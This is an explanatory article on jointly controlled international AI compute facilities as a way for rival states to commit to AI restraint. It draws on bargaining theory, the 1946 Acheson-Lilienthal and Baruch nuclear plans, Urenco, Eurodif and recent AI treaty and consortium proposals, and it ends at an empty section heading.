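# Jointly controlled international compute facilities as a way to bind states to AI restraint

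## Why states cannot simply promise restraint, and what joint control adds

A jointly controlled international compute facility is a data centre for advanced AI that two or more states run together, under an arrangement that stops any of them from using it alone. Researchers and policy writers have proposed several versions since 2023, with rivals such as the United States and China in mind. The proposals are meant to address a weakness in ordinary treaties. Two rival governments may both prefer slower and more careful AI development to an all-out race, and sincerely say so, yet each has reason to doubt that the other will keep its word once breaking it becomes advantageous. Advocates of joint control want to place the machines needed to break such a promise where no state can switch them on alone.

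### The machines at issue

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called model weights. Developers produce the weights by training, in which a cluster of specialised chips processes enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model does its tasks well. Inference is using the finished model to get answers or work from it. Compute is the computing power that training and inference use and, by extension, the chips that provide it. A workload is any single job on a cluster, whether a training run, a stretch of inference or an experiment.

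Chips are the easiest input to an AI model to control. Data, algorithms and finished weights can be copied at almost no cost, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without having trained it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), still the standard treatment, explains why governments can control chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power, which is hard to hide. An owner can physically keep others away from a chip, computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies can make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The same brief gives a doubling time of roughly six months for frontier training compute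 over a decade, which compounds to a factor of about a million.

Controlling compute gives only partial control over AI. Sastry and colleagues list, among other limits of any policy built on chips, better algorithms and small specialised models that could be dangerous while using little compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers also now widely use extra compute at inference to improve what a model can do. A rule that covers only training misses those improvements.

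### Why a promise is not enough

The political scientist James Fearon described the general form of this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so for any war there should be some settlement, reached beforehand, that would have left both better off. Fearon gives two reasons why governments sometimes fail to reach it. The first is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and may bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to fighting but cannot reach it because at least one would later have an incentive to break it, and no authority above them can enforce it.

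Fearon's simplest case is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both lived in peace than face an open gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace. Meeting every day does not solve this, because the usual remedy for cheating in repeated dealings is to cheat back next time, and a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

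Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is *f* if it strikes first and *s* if it waits for the other side to strike, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the harm war does to each side, as a share of the value of what they are fighting over. When *f* − *s* > *c*₁ + *c*₂, no division of the prize is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon doubted that this extreme often occurs. He noted that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not reason in such extreme terms. More often, the advantage of striking first reduces the number of workable bargains but still leaves some.

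Shifting power creates a slower version of the same problem. Suppose one state is weaker today but will be stronger next year. It would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, because it does not want to be attacked in the meantime. But next year it will have every reason to press its advantage, and its rival, foreseeing this, may prefer to fight now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that surprise attacks and shifting power lead to war through the same mechanism, a change in power that is large and fast compared with what both sides save by not fighting. In the simplest form of the model, where both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state fights if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning from one period to the next. If war destroys a fifth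 of the prize, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points. A rise of 40 points in one period crosses it, but the same rise spread evenly over four periods does not, because each step is only 10 points. Speed will therefore matter a good deal when a trained model is what shifts power.

In these examples, the two sides understand each other correctly and need not be especially greedy. Fearon says explicitly that the distrust comes from their situation and would persist even if they knew each other's motives perfectly, so summits and better acquaintance do not remove it. Neither does a referee whose rulings are only advice. Powell compares the problem to a contract dispute, where arbitration saves both parties money over going to court, but only if the loser cannot ignore the award.

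Fearon did briefly suggest one way out. A rising state can have an interest in giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. He had in mind the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. The transfer has to be reliable, though, and it is risky to give a rival something it can use to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wished to avoid. States bargaining over chips would face the same problem, because whoever held the chips would be stronger in the next round of bargaining. Joint control is an attempt to limit that source of strength without handing it to the other side.

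### Two states and a payoff table

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a simple model of the AI version. Two countries compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Restraint in this model therefore means slower and safer development, not a halt. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops to *x*. If either accelerates, each country loses *c*, which represents the added danger of losing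 control of the AI, of misuse and of war.

For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 2, the expected payoffs are as follows, with State 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.6, 6.4 |
| **State 1 races** | 6.4, 1.6 | 4, 4 |

State 1 does better by racing whatever State 2 does. It gets 6.4 instead of 6 if State 2 holds back, and 4 instead of 1.6 if State 2 races. State 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 4, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it persists as long as the gain from being the only one to race, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), exceeds *c*. The gain here is 2.4. If *c* rises to 3, a lone racer gets 5.4, which is less than the 6 it gets under mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual racing, because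 a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

Repetition helps less here than in most such games. In Abraham and colleagues' model, when countries choose again each round, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if mutual restraint leaves them better off in the meantime than mutual racing. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, and with it the threat of retaliation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) goes further and finds that repeated play intensifies the competition between the United States and China. In Root's models, conditions for cooperation arise only when both countries share an accumulating risk of catastrophe.

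How well the table fits the real race is disputed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it also risks great-power war and loss of control over the AI. In that case, a government that puts survival first should prefer mutual restraint to winning. In the model's terms, they think *c* is large.

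Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, and his doubts concern *A* − *B*. A state with a secure nuclear arsenal remains dangerous to invade or coerce whatever its rival's AI can do, so he finds it hard to see how winning the race would bring a sudden jump in military power. If either objection is right, the incentive to cheat is weaker than the table suggests, and so is the case for an elaborate device to prevent cheating. But governments act on the payoffs they believe they face. An essay in Lawfare that is itself critical of the race describes its participants as convinced that the winner will rule the world, and if one government believes this, the other has to plan for it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong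 that applies Fearon's argument to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state reaches superintelligence.

### Revealing a breach, punishing it and making it hard

Verification reveals a breach of an agreement, deterrence threatens to punish it, and binding makes it impossible, slow or expensive to commit. People often conflate the three when arguing about AI treaties, although a scheme can be good at one and useless at another.

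*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, relies heavily on verification. It would cap the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would place inspectors alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, where they could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to conceal. Under both schemes, the other parties would learn of a violation early and reliably. But the state that cheated would still have the chips, and it could finish the run unless someone intervened.

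Verification also carries risks for the state being inspected. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces, whereas military and civilian AI are so similar and so entangled that a thorough inspection would expose military and industrial secrets. They conclude that arms control for AI itself is close to hopeless. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic about technical ways around this problem, but it reports that experts disagree about whether checks can be built into the chips. Some estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

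In the same volume, Miles Brundage lists the familiar ways to deter states from breaking an agreement: tariffs, financial restrictions, embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of action by a coalition of complying states. These penalties work while the coalition can still hurt the offender. They may come too late if the breach gives the offender what states were racing to obtain.

Binding limits a state's means of abandoning restraint without changing its motive for doing so. Sastry and colleagues include a version of it among their enforcement options, in which several parties share control over risky training runs. The UN board mentions neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, but for verification, so that rivals could run sensitive computations there without revealing secrets. Depending on its rules, the same facility could be used to check claims or to restrict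 how the machines are used.

Joint control is meant to stop a state from defecting, but it can only delay one whose soldiers surround the facility. Its strength is best measured by breakout time, the time a defector needs after the first breach to gain a capability that the others cannot match or stop. By Powell's reasoning, a facility that spreads a sudden shift in power over several years may save the bargain even though it cannot prevent the shift. Joint control also provides some verification, because a state that needs permission for each workload has to disclose something about what it wants to run. Any punishment for defection still has to come from outside the arrangement.

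### Four questions about a shared facility

Joint control in the strict sense means that a facility cannot run a workload unless two or more states consent. Whether a given design meets that standard, and for how long it would go on doing so under strain, depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who owns the machines?
- Where do they stand?
- Who can start a workload?
- Who can stop one?

Suppose two rival states, Norland and Sudmark, build a facility with 100,000 chips on Norland's coast. Each owns half of it through a joint company. Both governments must enter their own cryptographic keys to start a workload, but either can stop one alone at any time.

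The two keys, rather than the half shares, keep Norland from running whatever it likes. The shares determine who pays, who profits and who gets the chips if the venture breaks up. If each partner could use its own half of the chips without the other's consent, the joint facility would restrain neither of them.

The rule for stopping a workload matters when a state has approved it because of a mistake or a lie. Sudmark might approve what Norland describes as inference for weather forecasting, then discover that it is a training run. If either state can stop a workload alone, Sudmark can shut it down the same afternoon, but if stopping requires both states' agreement, Norland can refuse and let the run finish. However, a state that can stop workloads alone can also halt the other's legitimate work, perhaps as leverage in a dispute over fishing rights.

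The facility's coastal location also favors Norland, whose army can reach the building within an hour, while Sudmark's cannot. The keys therefore restrain Norland only for as long as its engineers would need to bypass them, or for as long as it fears Sudmark's response.

The four answers also apply only to what is inside the shared facility. If Norland smuggles out the weights of a model that the partners trained together, it can run that model on its own chips. And if it has another 200,000 chips in commercial data centres, joint control of the 100,000 in the facility hardly restrains it. Companies have announced data-centre investments totalling hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A shared facility restrains a state only to the extent that it contains the chips that matter, or that some other rule keeps the state's remaining chips from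 being used for the same work.

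## International ownership of nuclear plants as the precedent

Governments have considered putting dangerous facilities under international ownership before. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the physicist among them, and the other three came from industry. After about seven weeks, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946), which historians usually call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed that an international agency own every mine and plant that a bomb programme needs.

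The United States had a monopoly on the bomb at the time, but few of the people involved expected it to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who both sat on Acheson's committee, had argued during the war that the Anglo-American lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Powell's declining state likewise has a reason to seek a binding bargain while it is still ahead.

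### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and enforced by inspectors, which was the remedy most people then had in mind. Peaceful atomic power and bomb-making use the same mines, refineries and plants for much of the process, so an inspector at a national plant would have to determine what its owner intended to do with the product.

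Inspection would have been difficult in practice. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes by pumping gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would accept such dreary police work. Without good scientists, the inspectors would fall behind and be unable to search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

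They gave more weight to politics. Inspectors questioning a country's citizens would be challenging its good faith every day, and incidents of obstruction or bribery, real or alleged, would follow. Each government would also fear that its rival was cheating, and that fear would itself be a strong reason to start a secret programme. Fearon described much the same problem half a century later.

The plan kept inspection, but international ownership made it easier. If only the agency may mine uranium or run a separation plant, any other mine or plant is a violation, so inspectors have to find it but need not judge its purpose. The consultants thought that a secret programme large enough to matter would involve so many conspicuous steps between mine and bomb that no state could hide them all.

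### What the Authority would own, and where

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international agency called the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries, the plants that separate uranium-235 and the reactors that make plutonium. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, partly so that no government could know more about them than it did. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state concerned to let the Authority in.

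States and companies could do the rest under licence, including running research reactors, making medical isotopes and eventually operating power stations on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with other isotopes so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a difficult separation. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it to them. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state which diverted the fuel from one such power station would need about two or three years to make a small number of weapons. But the fuel had to come from the Authority's own dangerous reactors, which would generate about as much power as the safe ones. About half of all atomic power would therefore have come from plants that only the Authority could run.

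The Authority's international staff would have run the plants, and a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would have overseen them. The plan did not give member governments a say over each operation, so it was not joint control in the strict sense. The consultants relied on geography to deal with a government that turned against the scheme.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assumed that a host state could seize any plant on its soil and that a UN guard would be "little more than a token". The charter would therefore spread plants and stockpiles among the nations according to a fixed plan, so that if a state seized the ones on its territory, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, too dilute for weapons. Under those conditions, according to the report, a state would still need a year or more after a seizure to make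 enough bombs to affect a war. The seizure would warn other states, which could spend that year preparing. In terms of Powell's model, dispersal keeps the shift in power from a breach small and slow.

The consultants' plan would distribute the dangerous plants among countries for strategic reasons, even where other locations made more economic sense. A host country could choose the site within its borders and use the by-product electricity. The consultants pointed out that with Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos all in the United States, other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own, and that plants on their own soil would be a better safeguard.

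Dispersing the plants preserves equality between rivals but does not necessarily restrain them. If one host seized its plants, the others would have strong reason to seize theirs, and an arms race would begin from equal positions, with bomb-making plants in several countries instead of one. The consultants accepted that this could happen, and one of their criteria for any plan was that a state such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

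The balance would also have come late, because the Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants and finally work on explosives. The United States could keep making bombs until a later stage, which the consultants left to negotiation. They told American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the facilities would still be in the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the information needed to discuss the plan might shorten a rival's five-year programme by up to a year. Under the same schedule, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to uranium surveys while the United States kept its bombs.

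### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority, the dispersal of plants and the transfer by stages. In places it softened ownership to "managerial control or ownership", and it warned that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safeguard.

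Baruch's main addition was a demand that the treaty set penalties in advance for offences that included possessing a bomb, separating weapons material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. The consultants had relied on early warning and left the response to governments. Baruch also wanted to prevent any country from using a veto to protect an offender. Under the UN Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto Security Council sanctions, even against themselves.

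He argued that there would be little time for debate. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, a state that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. But removing the veto would not have made it less dangerous to punish the Soviet Union or the United States. Forcing either to give up a seized plant would probably have meant war, and governments prepared to fight one would hardly have needed the Council's permission. Removing the veto would have mattered more for a smaller state that a great power would otherwise have used its veto to protect.

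Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a different treaty, the three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled Washington that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and provide for the destruction of existing stocks. Gromyko wanted the ban before the control system, while Baruch wanted a working control system before the United States gave up anything, so each proposal required the other side to surrender its advantage first.

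In July Gromyko rejected the American plan both as a whole and in its parts. Moscow softened its position on inspection somewhat in the autumn, after Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to its delegation, warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. Cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Foreign Minister Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and that Stalin approved the proposal on 9 November. National governments would have kept ownership of the plants.

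On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the report from going further. Talks continued without result until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

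### Which reasons for the failure concern joint ownership

The early Cold War explains much of this. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. The Wilson Center suggests that the Soviet counter-proposals also served to deny the Americans any diplomatic gain from their monopoly. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country was not interested in the American proposals.

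*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, also criticises the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from the episode for technologies such as AI. It finds that radical schemes can win broad support in the face of an extreme danger, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, no design would have succeeded in 1946, and the failure is weak evidence about whether the Authority's plants, which nobody built, would have been safe from seizure.

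Some Soviet objections, however, were to international ownership itself, and any state that expected to be outvoted could have raised them. Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet delegate, argued that the plan denied states' sovereignty and that the control body could easily paralyse a country's development. An agency that decided where to put reactors, how much they produced and who could lease fuel would have had real power over a national economy. Moscow could see from the ten-to-nothing vote how a majority inside such an agency might behave.

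International ownership did not remove the problem of access. The Authority's geologists would have needed the right to re-survey any region as knowledge improved, although the consultants hoped that the areas involved would shrink. Foreign survey teams were themselves a security risk for a closed and militarily weaker state. The order of the transition would have caused trouble even between less hostile powers, because one state has to hand over machines, information or mines first, and the state that is ahead has the most to lose by doing so.

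### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge designs

The joint nuclear plants that governments did build were more modest, and the partners were mostly friendly states. Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created to enrich uranium, comes closest to joint control. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes, can produce either. Enriching natural uranium to 5 per cent takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

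The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo in the Netherlands on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971 (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*, 1970). A committee of the three governments supervises the industrial company and decides unanimously. A British minister told Parliament that the committee would be responsible for safeguards, security and agreements with other countries (Hansard, 1969). The partners planned an initial capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year, split between Almelo and Capenhurst in England. Separative work measures enrichment effort, and roughly five tonnes of it will turn natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, so the two plants together could have supplied about 70 bombs a year if used for weapons.

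The partners jointly held the company, its technology and a veto over where either went. Each host could still have seized the plant on its own soil, though no partner has ever tried. Splitting the capacity between countries reduced what a seizure would gain, much as the 1946 consultants had intended. West Germany had no Urenco plant until Gronau opened in 1985. All three partners were NATO members, so the arrangement has never faced the kind of rivalry that joint control of AI is meant to survive.

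Urenco's centrifuge designs leaked through a contractor. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo site helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He went home at the end of 1975 with designs and lists of suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, reached weapons-grade in the early 1980s and tested bombs in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the prosecution had not served the summons properly.

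The translation job existed because the partners had pooled their designs. Each additional partner brought its own contractors and vetting, so all three were only as secure as the weakest of them. The committee could veto exports, but this did not stop a man from copying documents.

Urenco later shared the use of its centrifuges without sharing the knowledge of how to make them. In 2005 the three governments and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff, which covers a joint venture in centrifuge technology between Urenco and the French company Areva. According to the treaty text from the UK Government, Areva intended to use the process for purposes other than weapons. The treaty entered into force on 1 July 2006, according to the copy held by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive. The joint venture supplies centrifuges to plants in France and the United States as a "black box", meaning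 that the operator runs the sealed machines but does not learn how to build them.

### Eurodif and the fuel Iran did not receive

Eurodif shows what a share in a plant is worth when another country controls the plant. France founded the company in 1973 with several European partners to build a large uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10 per cent share through a joint company with the French. Iran also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards construction and expected a tenth of the output in return.

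After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cut back the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It later asked for enriched uranium, and France refused. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but never received any enriched uranium.

The partners jointly held shares and claims on the product, while France held the plant and the technology. France could therefore withhold the product without seizing anything. No comparable theft of technology came out of Eurodif, and Iran's stake gave it no access to the enrichment process. Iranian officials have since cited the affair as a reason for enriching uranium at home. The case shows that withholding a shared product can push the excluded partner towards a national programme, but not that France would have cheated a partner in good standing,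 because Iran's government had broken off the arrangement first.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, set up a reserve of reactor fuel to ease states' fear of losing their supply. The agency signed a host agreement with Kazakhstan on 27 August 2015, and the fuel arrived in two deliveries in late 2019. The reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, enough for roughly one core of a typical large reactor. A state can buy from it if political or other exceptional circumstances cut off its normal supply, provided the state meets the IAEA's safeguards conditions and pays in advance.

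The IAEA owns the fuel in the bank, and its director general decides on requests. Kazakhstan could physically seize the stock, but it has no enrichment plant to turn the fuel into weapons material. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so Russia or China could obstruct deliveries, although the IAEA has transit agreements with both. Nothing has leaked, but no state has drawn on the bank, so it has not been tested in a crisis.

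### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Enriched uranium gives its supplier lasting influence because reactors use it up. A customer who breaks the rules this year will need more fuel later. Model weights are not used up, so a state that has copied them never needs a second delivery. A shared AI facility keeps comparable influence only if it supplies the model's outputs and never releases the weights.

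The table compares what a thief would gain in each case.

| Item | Used up by use? | Easy to copy? | What a thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Yes | No | An enrichment plant and a weapon design |
| Centrifuge designs | No | Yes | Special materials, precise parts and years of engineering |
| AI chips | No, though they age | No | A building, power and skilled staff |
| Model weights | No | Yes | Enough chips to run the model |

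The designs Khan stole are the nearest nuclear parallel to stolen weights, but Pakistan needed more than two years to enrich any uranium with them and several more to reach weapons-grade. A state that already has a large data centre could use stolen weights far sooner, so other states would not have the year of warning that made dispersed plants tolerable in 1946.

Chips resemble enrichment plants more closely, since both have permitted and forbidden uses. But whoever seizes an enrichment plant must still produce the material and make it into a bomb, whereas whoever seizes a cluster can start a forbidden training run as soon as they get past the locks. Spreading clusters among rivals would still keep any one of them from gaining a monopoly by seizure, but it would leave all of them able to race.

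The 1946 plan also had a simpler industry to take over. Uranium was the only natural starting material for a chain reaction, and Barnard and colleagues conceded that the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron had worked too. One government owned almost all the production plants, whereas companies already own large numbers of AI chips and use them for ordinary business. To copy the consultants' rule that an unauthorised plant is a violation in itself, governments would have to ban large private clusters or put them under the shared agency.

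They would then have to keep revising the threshold at which a cluster counts as dangerous, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The consultants foresaw a similar difficulty with reactors. They asked how an agency could take back activities it had left to national governments if new discoveries made those activities dangerous, and they left the answer to the negotiators.

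## Proposals for shared AI facilities

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several AI facilities for states to share. Most of the proposals are less detailed than the 1946 consultants' plan for reactors, and they differ on the facility's purpose. Some researchers want it to hold back AI progress by putting the most dangerous machines under the control of an institution that can decline to use them. Others want it to be the best laboratory in the world, so that its members have no reason to race each other. Few proposals specify who could start or stop a workload, although joint control depends on it.

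### Monitored national sites

Governments could also halt AI progress without sharing any machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, proposes such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its draft, each country would gather its AI chips into monitored sites, and nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, elsewhere. Training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs, would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval.

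A similar draft treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to its notes, large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, supervised by their own government and an international agency. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

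Under both drafts, the current owners keep the machines in their home countries. The coalition can refuse permission for a training run, but it cannot turn the machines off. If a state went ahead anyway, the others would have to rely on sanctions or, as a last resort, on disrupting or destroying the site, which is easier when the chips are all in one place.

Figures in the notes on the book's website show how little time this could leave. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the legal limit of 10²⁴, which is why clusters of that size can escape monitoring. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times as many chips, so at the same efficiency it would pass the limit in about three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in 12 days.

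MIRI concedes that breakout time might be too short while the chips exist. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that supply them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose to keep the chips so people could continue using today's models.

A facility is under joint control when its hardware physically cannot run a workload without the coalition's permission. If the chips at a monitored site needed a second state's key to start, the host would have to break the lock before it could run a workload without that state's consent.

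### A shared cluster for checking models

States could start by jointly controlling much less compute than frontier training requires. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, has proposed a trusted compute cluster for verification and evaluation, where states and developers would check AI models rather than build them.

Suppose Norland wants proof that Sudmark's new model cannot help design a weapon. Sudmark will not hand over the weights, and Norland will not reveal its test questions, because Sudmark could then train the model to pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a partial solution, the trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a chip. This area could be restricted to running code that both states have approved, while hiding each state's data from the other. The same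 hardware could help confirm that the weights under test are the ones Sudmark actually uses. However, existing chips may not withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state, and evaluation methods are not yet developed enough to establish many of the properties that states would care about.

Such a cluster meets the strict definition of joint control because both states must approve the code, but that control covers only a test. Its owner and location matter less than whether both states can inspect the hardware. Seizing it would yield few chips, although it might contain the other state's model weights. If Sudmark has a second model that it has not declared, a clean result for the declared model is no evidence about the other one.

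Another MIRI paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), proposes a way to verify computations without a machine that both sides trust. Devices would tap the network inside existing data centres so that the parties could repeat some of the computations and confirm that the owner ran what it declared. The inspected and inspecting states would each bring computers they trust and compare the results. This would be easier to agree on than a shared cluster, but the host would keep full control of the data centre, so the system could reveal a breach but not slow it down.

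### Holding progress back

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early proposal for a shared facility that would restrain AI development. MAGIC would be a treaty organisation and the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs elsewhere above a threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, and require cloud companies to enforce the ban. They would also restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules. The scheme resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

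The restraint would come from the order in which MAGIC did its work. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and try to build equally capable ones whose workings researchers understand and whose abilities have known limits. It would move on to stronger models, slowly, only after proving these safe. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

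Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site in a country like Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Staff would work in separate groups on machines with no internet connection, and accept monitoring of their private lives and limits on their later employment. The consortium would both start training runs and abort them at signs of danger. The proposal does not give member governments keys or vetoes over particular runs, so this is not joint control in the strict sense, and a state that gained control of the management could start runs without the other members' consent.

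Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge some drawbacks. Many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed institution, so the proposal allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be harder to secure. Safety research could also be dangerous if it leaked. For example, a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model might make the largest models much more capable, and a member planning to defect would have good reason to take it home. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member states. MAGIC would be just one more laboratory without a worldwide ban, but they do not discuss how governments might come to accept one.

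In the *AI 2040* scenario (2026), the United States and China agree to slow AI down and move their computing complexes to countries outside the agreement. One reply to the scenario suggests a simpler arrangement, replacing the separate complexes with a joint project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. All training chips would go to one place, run jointly by the United States and China, perhaps with other major countries.

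A shared facility would make inspection much easier, because there would be only one site and every party would already have people inside. It would also remove the scenario's requirement that the parties publish all their advances in algorithms, some of which could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But staff from both countries would learn the advances and have a strong incentive to smuggle them out. Control of the building would be extremely valuable, so the parties would fight over its location. The reply leaves open who could start or stop a run and notes that disputes would be hard to settle.

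CERN is also a weak precedent for a project between rivals. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that CERN's research has no significant military use, so its members can make decisions on scientific grounds. A government would find it harder to leave decisions about a militarily important AI model to scientists.

### Building the best laboratory

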